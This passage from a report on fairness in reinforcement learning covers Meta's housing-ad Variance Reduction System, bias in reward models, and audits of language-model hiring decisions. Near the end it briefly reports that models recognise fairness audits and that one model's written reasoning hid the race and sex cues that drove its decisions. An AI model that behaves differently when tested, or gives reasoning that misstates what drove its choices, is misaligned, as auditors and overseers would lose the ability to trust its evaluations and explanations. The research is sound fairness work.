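Exploration also helps a group only where the system is uncertain about it. Women made up about a third of the applicants, so they were already fairly familiar to the system. Both programs chose more women than the recruiters did (34 per cent), but the exploring program chose fewer (38 per cent) than the supervised one (41 per cent). The limit is more serious at an employer that has interviewed thousands of women and, out of prejudice, hired few. The system's estimate for a woman there might be 0.15, give or take 0.02. Even at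 the top of that range, 0.17, she would lose to candidate 1 under the upper-confidence, greedy and meritocratic rules.

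## Meta's use of reinforcement learning to balance housing ads

Li and colleagues tested programs only on old records. In 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began using reinforcement learning to influence live decisions about which Americans see housing ads. It built the system, called the Variance Reduction System, to settle a discrimination case with the US government. Missing an ad harms someone less than losing a job or a loan, but people are unlikely to apply for a flat they have never heard of.

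### Unequal audiences from neutral targeting

An advertiser decides who may see its ad, and Meta then decides who does see it. Whenever a user scrolls to a space for an ad, Meta holds an auction among the ads that could fill it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's value in this auction:

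$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. A small difference in this prediction can have a large effect on who sees the ad. Suppose a letting agent's ad has a bid of 100 and a quality score of 0.5, and Meta predicts that 3 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men will click on it. The ad is worth 3.5 when the user is a woman and 2.5 when the user is a man. If the strongest competing ad is always worth 3, Meta shows the agent's ad to every woman and no men, even though the agent did not target it by sex.

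In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues showed that Facebook delivered job ads to different audiences even when the targeting was identical. Ads they bought for lumber-industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, while their ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 per cent female. They found skewed delivery of housing ads too. Because the advertiser's instructions were the same each time, the differences came from how Meta's system responded to the ads.

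The campaign group Global Witness ran a similar test with real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using neutral pictures and wording. It also found that Facebook chose the audience partly by sex. In an October 2026 interview for Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at a Dutch women's rights organisation, said the Dutch human rights institute had ruled that Meta's delivery of job ads discriminated by sex.

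### The settlement of June 2022

The US case began with an investigation by the federal housing department. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government filed a complaint under the Fair Housing Act on 21 June 2022, alleging that Meta discriminated by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. One allegation was that Meta's algorithms relied on some of these attributes to choose who saw housing ads. A court approved a settlement six days later, so no judge decided whether the allegations were true.

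Meta agreed to stop offering housing advertisers Special Ad Audience, a tool that looked for users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed not to offer them targeting options related to the protected attributes. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, but this was a trivial amount for the company, and its promise to build a new delivery system mattered far more.

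The complaint covered seven protected attributes, but Meta's system covers only sex and race. It wouldn't detect, for instance, that an ad rarely reached disabled people.

### Measuring the gap

The system compares two audiences for each ad. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The *actual audience* is the people to whom Meta shows this ad. Meta counts both in *impressions*, meaning single showings of an ad to a user. It calls the gap between them the variance, which has nothing to do with variance in statistics:

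$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\big|\text{eligible share}_g - \text{delivered share}_g\big|$$

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men get 40 per cent of the impressions and women get 60 per cent, the variance is half of 10 + 10, or 10 per cent. Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men to close the gap. For race, the sum covers four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else).

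Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) give Meta's own account of the system in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. They note that this measure resembles equal opportunity if one treats the advertiser's targeting as a test of who qualifies, and demographic parity if one doesn't.

The eligible share depends on both the number of eligible people and how many ads they see. If 500 eligible men each saw 100 ads last month and 500 eligible women each saw 150, women would make up half the people but 60 per cent of the baseline. An ad with equal numbers of impressions among men and women would then have a variance of 10 per cent.

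The baseline also depends on the audience the advertiser has chosen. If a landlord advertises only around a mostly white town, an ad with zero variance will still go mostly to white people.

The settlement sets targets for *coverage*, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. *DOJ Provides Settlement Update with Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023) reports that, among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep variance for sex within 10 per cent for 82.6 per cent of ads by April 2023 and 91.7 per cent by the end of that year.

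| Attribute and limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

These limits are loose for small groups. If 8 per cent of an ad's eligible audience is Black and Meta shows the ad to no Black users, the variance can be as low as 8 per cent, which is within the 10 per cent limit. That ad would exceed the 5 per cent limit, but nearly two fifths of large ads are allowed to do so.

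### Estimating race and adding noise

Users tell Meta their sex but mostly not their race, so Meta estimates race with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, a method from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It combines census figures on surnames with census figures on postcodes:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, postcode}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{postcode} \mid \text{race})$$

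Suppose 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, and a postcode is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and postcode figures for each group gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white. A resident with that surname therefore has an estimated 1.2 in 1.8, or 67 per cent, chance of being Black. In a postcode that is home to the same proportion of all Black Americans as of all white Americans, the estimate for that surname is 40 per cent.

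Meta assigns people to their most probable group, with a threshold of 50 per cent. It would therefore count the first person as Black and the second as white, whatever their actual race, so its measurement of the gap can fail to count Black people in mostly white areas as Black.

Meta then adds random noise to the counts, so that nobody can work out one person's estimated race from a change in the totals. This technique is *differential privacy*. For each batch of impressions, the noise comes from a bell curve with variance (in the statistical sense)

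$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the typical error is about 10 impressions per batch. If a batch has 100 impressions, the errors add up to about 31 after 1,000 impressions, or 3 per cent of the total, and to 97 after 10,000, or 1 per cent. These settings are made up, because Meta has not published ε or the batch size, an omission that Imana and colleagues criticise. The noise makes small ads harder to correct and gives Meta a ready explanation for any discrepancy an outsider finds.

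### Changing the bids

The learning part of the system is a *controller* that decides, for each housing ad in each auction, whether to change its bid. Its state has two parts. The first is a list of numbers summarising the user's behaviour, which a separate model learns from data on ad clicks, without using sex or race. The second is the direction of the ad's current gap. For example, the state shows that an ad has reached too few women, but not how many percentage points short it is.

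The system can either raise the bid or leave it alone. To raise it, the system multiplies the bid part of the ad's total value by a fixed number. The letting agent's ad was worth 2.5 for a male user, of which 2 came from the bid and 0.5 from the quality score. To match the competing ad at 3, it would need a multiplier of (3 − 0.5)/2, or 1.25. The engineers calculated this figure for many past auctions and chose a multiplier large enough to take the ad to the top in about 40 per cent of them. Instead of leaving the bid alone, a second version of the system lowers it enough to take the ad to the bottom about 85 per cent of the time.

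The reward is the number of impressions shown to groups the ad has reached too little, minus the number shown to groups it has reached too much. If an ad has reached too few women, and its next ten impressions go to seven women and three men, the reward is 7 − 3 = 4. The controller receives the reward only after the tenth impression, with noise added, and receives no data on which of the ten users were women.

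Timmaraju and colleagues therefore train a neural network to divide each delayed reward among the users who produced it. The network gives each user a score, and training adjusts it to reduce

$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(s_i) - R\Big|$$

Here $f(s_i)$ is the score for the $i$-th user in a batch of $k$, and $R$ is the reward for the batch. Over many batches, the network learns which kinds of users tend to appear when the reward is high. The controller then raises the bid whenever the score is positive.

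A user with probability $p$ of being a woman adds $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ to the reward on average, which is positive when $p$ is above one half. So although the network never receives anyone's sex, it has to learn to predict it from their behaviour. Like the screening programs described earlier, it relies on proxies, but it uses them to narrow a gap.

Meta trained one controller for sex and another for race, and combines their outputs by a vote. A tie counts as a vote against raising the bid, so the bid goes up only if both controllers vote to raise it.

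| User | Sex controller | Race controller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | Raise | Raise | Raise |
| Black man | Don't raise | Raise | Don't raise |
| White woman | Raise | Don't raise | Don't raise |
| White man | Don't raise | Don't raise | Don't raise |

In the version that also lowers bids, "don't raise" means "lower". A Black man would then be less likely to see the ad, even though it has reached too few Black people. The engineers also tried giving more weight to the attribute with the larger gap, but found that equal votes worked best.

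### A contextual bandit in practice

Timmaraju and colleagues describe the task as a Markov decision process, but observe that the controller's actions don't affect later states within a batch, because users behave as they would have anyway and the system updates the gap only when the batch ends. The best policy is therefore to maximise the immediate reward, as in a contextual bandit, and they call standard reinforcement learning algorithms "unnecessarily complex" for the problem.

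That makes the system weak evidence for the long-term methods described earlier. It doesn't account for whether people who see more housing ads later behave differently, although Meta recalculates its summaries of users every day from data that includes their clicks on ads. The engineers trained the system on a simulator that replayed past auctions with random changes to the bids, and the policy stays fixed in use, so it doesn't learn by experimenting on users.

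### The live test

Meta tested both versions of the system on its platforms for two weeks. Timmaraju and colleagues report how much each version reduced the share of ads outside the 10 per cent limit, counting only ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Version | Sex, simulated | Sex, live | Estimated race, simulated | Estimated race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising bids only | 84.08% | 53.77% | 50.79% | 30.45% |
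| Raising and lowering bids | 92.25% | 76.36% | 67.68% | 53.95% |

Every live result was worse than the simulated one. In the worst case, race with upward changes only, the live reduction was three fifths of the simulated one. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the gap to the overhead of running the system on live traffic and to a simulator that doesn't fully reproduce the auctions. Most of the results in earlier sections come from simulators much cruder than Meta's, so they may overstate real performance by at least as much.

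The system did better on sex than on race, probably in part because it is harder to guess whether someone belongs to a minority. A controller meant to reach more Black users raises the bid only for people who are more likely than not to be in a neglected group, and few users' behaviour will be distinctive enough to meet that threshold.

The percentages are relative to ads without the system, and the paper doesn't give the share of those ads that exceeded the limit. If that share was 40 per cent for sex, the better version would have cut it to 9.5 per cent. That would just meet the final target for ads of this size, which is for no more than 9.8 per cent to exceed the limit. The paper also doesn't report whether the cost of the ads or the number of people who saw them changed.

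### Checking compliance

The settlement required an outside reviewer, whom Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent. The reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, tested the calculations on artificial data and recomputed the variance of each housing ad from totals that Meta supplied. It published five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. In December 2023, Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that the second report had confirmed the system met its targets.

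A reviewer working from Meta's totals can check the arithmetic but can do little to verify the totals themselves. Guidehouse bought no test ads and received no information about costs.

### The 2025 audit

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system on real ads. They bought each ad twice and declared only one copy as a housing ad, which should switch the system on. Since Meta can reject undeclared housing ads, the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran one pair for each combination of six ads, two protected attributes and three audiences, for a total of 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions on average.

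The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, white men, Black women and white women. Meta tells advertisers which area an ad's viewers live in, but not their race. For the race tests, the researchers took only Black voters from some areas and only white voters from others, so that a viewer's area revealed their race.

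The researchers also needed the eligible shares, which Meta does not disclose. They estimated these by averaging the delivered shares of all the ads that had the system switched on, which gave 42 per cent Black and 45 per cent male. This is circular, because it assumes the system works in order to test whether it works. But they also checked how many people on each list Meta had matched to real accounts, and got almost the same figures, 43 per cent Black and 45 per cent male.

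The system reduced the racial gap. The variance exceeded 10 per cent in all 18 pairs without the system, but with it was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. The test provides much less evidence about the system's effect on the gap between the sexes, since 15 of the 18 ads had a variance below 5 per cent even without it.

Switching it on also reduced the number of people who saw each ad by 9.82 per cent on average, and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02 per cent. These are nearly the same finding, because with a fixed budget, reaching fewer people raises the cost per person. The advertiser pays for the correction, and Meta doesn't report how much of the cost is due to the correction.

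The hair-product ad provided evidence of levelling down. The researchers expected it to go mostly to Black women, and ran it in six pairs of ads. In four pairs, both groups being compared saw less of the ad with the system on. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other gained nothing comparable. The researchers later corrected a mistake in their figures for men, but their conclusions did not change. These results can't establish how common levelling down is, because they come from only six pairs of ads for one product, which isn't a home or a job.

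The two copies of each ad went to different people so that the copies would not compete with each other, but they may therefore have faced different competition from other advertisers. If Meta treats declared housing ads differently in any way besides applying this system, the audit cannot separate that effect from the system's. Neither problem seems likely to explain why the racial gap shrank to under 10 per cent in every pair, but the cost figures are less certain.

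Meta extended the system to US employment and credit ads in October 2023, although it had no legal duty to. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair-product ad with three target audiences. In this small sample, the extension had little effect. Black users made up 60 to 65 per cent of the people who saw the ad when the researchers declared no category, 55 to 60 per cent when they declared it as employment or credit, and 43 to 44 per cent when they declared it as housing.

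### Gaps in the settlement's terms

Some of the audit's criticisms concern what Meta agreed to do, not how well its system does it. The targets are based on the number of impressions instead of the number of people who see an ad. If Meta shows a housing ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance is zero against a baseline of half men and half women, even though only one woman has seen the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people.

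The targets also count every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million, so Meta could meet them by correcting small advertisers' ads and leaving the largest ads uncorrected. To see how much this might matter, the researchers examined nearly 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and audience figures. The target for race lets 19 per cent of ads exceed the 10 per cent limit, and the largest 19 per cent of the political ads accounted for 78.9 per cent of those ads' impressions. The audit found no evidence that Meta has done this, and housing ads may vary less in size, but separate targets for large and small ads would remove the opportunity.

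The terms also do not prevent levelling down. A rule against reducing total impressions would help, but it could still leave one group worse off.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues then compared one $20 campaign using Meta's system with a much simpler method, four $5 campaigns aimed separately at Black men, white men, Black women and white women. In 36 comparisons, the split campaigns nearly always reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. A balanced audience therefore does not require the higher cost of Meta's system.

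The researchers point out that equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. If it costs $10 to show an ad to 1,000 women and $8 to show it to 1,000 men, then $5 for each sex buys 500 impressions for women and 625 for men, a variance of 5.6 per cent against an equal baseline. Meta could adjust the budgets as the results came in.

The larger obstacle is legal, because splitting a budget this way means choosing an ad's viewers by race and sex, which the settlement stops housing advertisers from doing. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget for advertisers using estimated attributes. But that would still sort individuals by race, and an American court could well regard it as disparate treatment. Meta's controller is less efficient, but it never receives anyone's race or sex. The audit also had accurate data from voter records, whereas Meta would have to rely on surnames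 and postcodes.

As a different solution, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends that platforms ask users which ads for economic opportunities they want to see, instead of guessing what is relevant to them. Someone looking for a flat could then ask to see ads for flats, even if they don't resemble the people who usually click on them.

### After court oversight

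When the parties agreed on the targets in January 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The settlement, which the Department has published, binds Meta for that term and any extension. It's unclear whether anyone sought an extension, or whether Meta has kept the system running since that date. A request from the government would have been surprising, given its campaign against disparate-impact liability.

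Meta's limits on advertisers were still in force a month before the deadline. Under *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for software developers updated on 21 May 2026, US housing advertisers may not target by sex or postcode and must include everyone within at least 15 miles of any place they choose. These limits date from 2019, before the government's case, so they may well outlast it. But they restrict only the advertiser, and the job ads of 2019 were skewed even though their targeting was neutral.

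If Meta switched the system off, advertisers would have trouble noticing, because Meta has never shown them its changes to their bids or the race of the people who see their ads. Researchers could check by repeating the paired test. If declaring an ad as housing no longer changed the racial make-up of its audience, the system would probably have stopped working.

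## Reinforcement learning and group bias in language models

Meta's ad controller chooses between two actions, while a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text of any length. Some employers now use these models to rate résumés. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then usually tune it with reinforcement learning to give answers people like.

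Tuning starts when people, or other AI models in their place, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. This is close to the contextual bandit described earlier in the report, with the prompt as the context and the whole answer as the action.

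Most reward models assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given prompt $x$, is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance. Only the difference between two answers to the same prompt matters, so the scores for different prompts need not be on the same scale. That causes trouble for anyone who wants to compare an answer given to a woman with one given to a man.

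A common training algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). It samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below their average. (The "group" here is a group of answers, not of people.)

### Whose preferences count

Bias can first enter through the raters. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, point out that developers often recruit raters who don't represent the model's users, and publish little about who those raters are.

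Recruiting a representative sample of raters would not solve everything, because a single score averages over people who disagree. Suppose 80 raters from group A and 20 from group B compare a blunt answer with a tactful one, and 70 per cent of A but only 10 per cent of B prefer the blunt one. The blunt answer gets the higher score because 58 of the 100 raters prefer it. A model trained only to maximise the score would always give the blunt answer, although 90 per cent of B prefer the tactful one.

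One remedy is to learn a separate reward for each group and maximise the benefit to the worst-served group, which is max-min welfare again. In this example, the model would be blunt half the time, so people in both groups would have a 50 per cent chance of getting the answer they prefer, instead of 70 per cent in A and 10 per cent in B.

In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues built a method of this kind, MaxMin-RLHF, which sorts raters into clusters by the choices they make. They reported that it improved results for minority clusters by over 33 per cent without making the majority worse off. But the clusters differed in taste, such as whether they preferred simple or expert explanations, so the result is only indirect evidence about race or sex. In a survey of fair reinforcement learning that year, Reuel and Ma listed fairness in this kind of tuning among the gaps in the literature.

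### What reward models have learnt

A reward model can also pick up associations that no rater intended. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found racial and gender bias in reward models by adding a short statement of identity to the answers the models compared. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) used expert-written academic text and found statistically significant unfairness between groups in every reward model it tested, though the better models tended to be fairer.

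In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2026) took pairs of prompts that differed only in one word for race or sex and should have had the same answer. They used Skywork, a widely available reward model, to score the same answer under both prompts in each pair.

| Extra score under the white or male prompt | All answers | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the Black or female prompt |
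|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.243 | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Sex | 0.236 | 0.379 | 0.088 |

The same answer usually got a higher score if the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. This gap has no effect on GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt. The harm comes from the difference between the last two columns. For sex, the scores amount to a constant bonus of about 0.23 for the male prompt, plus a bonus of about 0.15 for any answer scored under the prompt it was written for. The second bonus rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to the person's sex even when sex is irrelevant.

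Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on texts in mainstream American English and in African American Language, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. All 17 predicted human choices less accurately in the dialect, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave out a PIN when the prompt was in mainstream English, but it reversed that ranking in the dialect version.

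It is less clear whether reward models penalise the dialect itself. All 17 models scored answers 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations lower after software had translated them into the dialect. But when Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, only six models scored mainstream English higher and nine scored the dialect higher. Dialect speakers had rated the output of part of the translation software as only moderately natural, so some of the penalty may be for odd phrasing.

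In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten reward models and found small preferences, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, that changed direction with the subject. The reward models favoured mainstream English for problems about algorithms and the dialect for problems about planning. Language models were consistently less accurate on reasoning problems written in the dialect, by about 3 percentage points.

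### Audits of hiring decisions

The finished language model's decisions affect applicants, whatever the reward models have learnt. Most audits of these decisions use a method from labour economics, in which researchers send employers matched applications with different names. In one such experiment with about 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which American employers contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points.

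Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 language models. Each model received 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. The two applicants in a pair differed only in their names. The gaps for five of the models are below, in percentage points.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
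|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The oldest model favoured white applicants and men, much as human employers have. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear racial gap. Most also favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later tuning reversed the bias. This is plausible, but they didn't test the cause, and only one of their models dates from 2023.

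These gaps come from a small share of decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8 per cent. It chose only the white applicant in 953 of them and only the Black applicant in 443.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in the same unexpected direction. In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate removed nearly all the bias. They then kept that instruction and added details a real recruiter's prompt might contain, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. This produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. The gap for one model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to 11.

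The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted phrases about diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that the companies' own diversity language did not cause them. Asking the models to reason in writing first removed the racial gap in some tests, but it returned when the models were told to be highly selective. The written reasoning did not help detect the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, without ever mentioning either one in its reasoning.

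A preference for Black or female applicants is still discrimination under the laws described earlier, unless it qualifies as lawful positive action. A bias that nobody chose or knew about is unlikely to qualify.

The newest models may be less biased. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the gap in interview decisions between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, and Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. List order mattered at least as much as race, with candidates listed first gaining about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four.

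That is reassuring, with two reservations. The prompts were minimal and lacked the details that brought the bias back in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. When asked afterwards what an obvious audit had been for, they called it a check for fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on disguised audits, in which the candidates also differed in quality. The models volunteered that explanation for only 2 per cent of the disguised audits.

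Salary estimates show the opposite pattern. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models what the applicant would earn. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. However, the versions differed in more than the name. The male versions used words like "decisive" and the female versions used words like "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way.

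In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues used the same wording for both sexes. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models when the prompt assigned the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it assigned the role of a senior expert. An employer who checks only who gets an interview could therefore conclude that a model favours women, and miss that it gives them lower pay estimates.

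### Age and sex together

Audits that vary only race and sex can also miss a bias that depends on age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, asked ChatGPT to write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names in 54 occupations. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 years less experience. US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women.

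ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men more than women, so older men scored highest. Among young applicants, though, women scored higher than men. In an audit that averaged over all ages, these opposite gender gaps could partly cancel out.

The effect is small. Each extra year of age added about 0.04 points more for a man than for a woman, or 1.2 points over 30 years. The résumés also differed in content, because ChatGPT had written a new one for each person. Unlike the name-swapping audits, the scores therefore don't show how it would treat a man and a woman with the same résumé, but they do show how a bias can pass from one use to another. If applicants use a chatbot to write their résumés and employers use one to score them, a woman could lose points for experience that the first chatbot left out.

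### Rewarding equal treatment

If reinforcement learning can teach a model to treat people differently, changing the reward might correct this. One approach gives the model two prompts that differ only in the protected attribute, and uses the penalty method described earlier to discourage any difference between the results.

Suppose the example firm trains a model to score résumés. The model's quality is 0.9, but it scores the same résumé 0.4 higher with a man's name than with a woman's. If the gap has a weight of 0.5, the model's reward is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. A useless model that gives everyone the same score has no gap, so if its quality is 0.6, its reward is 0.6 at any weight. Training would therefore favour the first model at a weight of 0.5, but the useless one at any weight above 0.75. At a weight of 1, for example, the first model's reward is only 0.5.

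A chatbot's answers are harder to compare than two numbers. Penalising every difference in wording would punish harmless ones, such as "she" for "he". Comparing the answers' reward scores avoids that, but the scores for two prompts aren't on the same scale. Demir and colleagues solve this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. If $x$ is the prompt about a woman, $x'$ the one about a man, and $y$ and $y'$ the answers to them, training tries to reduce

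$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

Here $\tau$ swaps the gendered words, so that an answer about a man reads as if it were about a woman. The first term compares the scores of the answers for men, rewritten for a woman, with the scores of the answers the woman actually got, all under the woman's prompt. The second does the reverse. Any bonus that the reward model gives to every answer under one prompt cancels out. Equal averages don't guarantee equal advice, since two quite different answers can have the same score.

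The researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts and used an AI model to sort them under rules drawn up with experts. The answer should be the same for both people in 1,737 pairs and should differ in 379, for example because a health risk depends on sex. They tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on text that mentioned no people, then trained it for 1,000 steps with either ordinary GRPO or one of four methods meant to equalise treatment.

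Ordinary training made the answers more helpful but more biased. It had the widest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Three AI judges also gave it the lowest marks for treating groups equally in substance, tone and assumptions about ability, and for not bringing up race or sex unasked. The method in the formula got the highest marks and was about as helpful as ordinary training.

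A method that matched the model's word choices did well on multiple-choice tests but not in open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a male change-management executive, that model described the job, but when asked about a female one, it made her responsible for gender inclusion. Another method, which averaged an answer's scores under the two prompts, led the model to add paragraphs of commentary about race or sex, perhaps because such paragraphs score well whoever the prompt is about.

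The methods slowed the growth of bias, but none left the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning. That starting model treated people alike but wasn't much help to anyone. Doubling the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 narrowed the DiscrimEval gap further, but lowered both the helpfulness score and the judges' marks.

Training on a realistic mixture of prompts, including those where the answer should differ, weakened the results. The judges still preferred the method's answers, but its DiscrimEval gap ended as wide as under ordinary training, and it did worse on questions where different treatment was correct. The three judges agreed only modestly after correcting for chance, so their marks are noisy.

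Other researchers have tried to correct the reward itself. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train the reward model under a fairness constraint, such as demographic parity or equalised odds, and prove that the fairness carries over to the language model. They report less bias with no loss of quality.

*BiasGRPO* (2026) trains a language model on a learned score for unbiased text, and finds that comparing only two answers at a time works significantly worse than comparing four or eight. Its examples of good answers are respectful replies and polite refusals. This goal differs from equal treatment, because a model can be polite about every group and still rate one group's résumés lower. *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (2025) recommends combining a fairness score with scores for relevance and accuracy, because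 a badly designed reward can produce superficial gains that make the model less useful.

### Realistic tasks

Demir and colleagues' tests did not include the company descriptions and selective hiring instructions under which Karvonen and Marks's anti-bias prompts failed. Their model is also far smaller than the ones employers are likely to use, and they trained it on only two contrasts, Black versus white and male versus female. The gains may well not carry over to a real hiring system.

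The method with the best results in realistic hiring prompts edits the model's internal activity instead of using reinforcement learning. Karvonen and Marks recorded that activity while the model processed text about people of different races and sexes, and found the direction in which the averages for each pair of groups differed. Whenever the model processed a résumé, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This cut the gaps between groups to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer can use this method only with a model whose internal workings it can access, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

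Published test scores may not show whether a model has the problem. In their system cards, which describe a new model's testing, Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported results on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. In Demir and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning made the model look less biased on BBQ, but its open-ended answers got worse on all four of the judges' measures.
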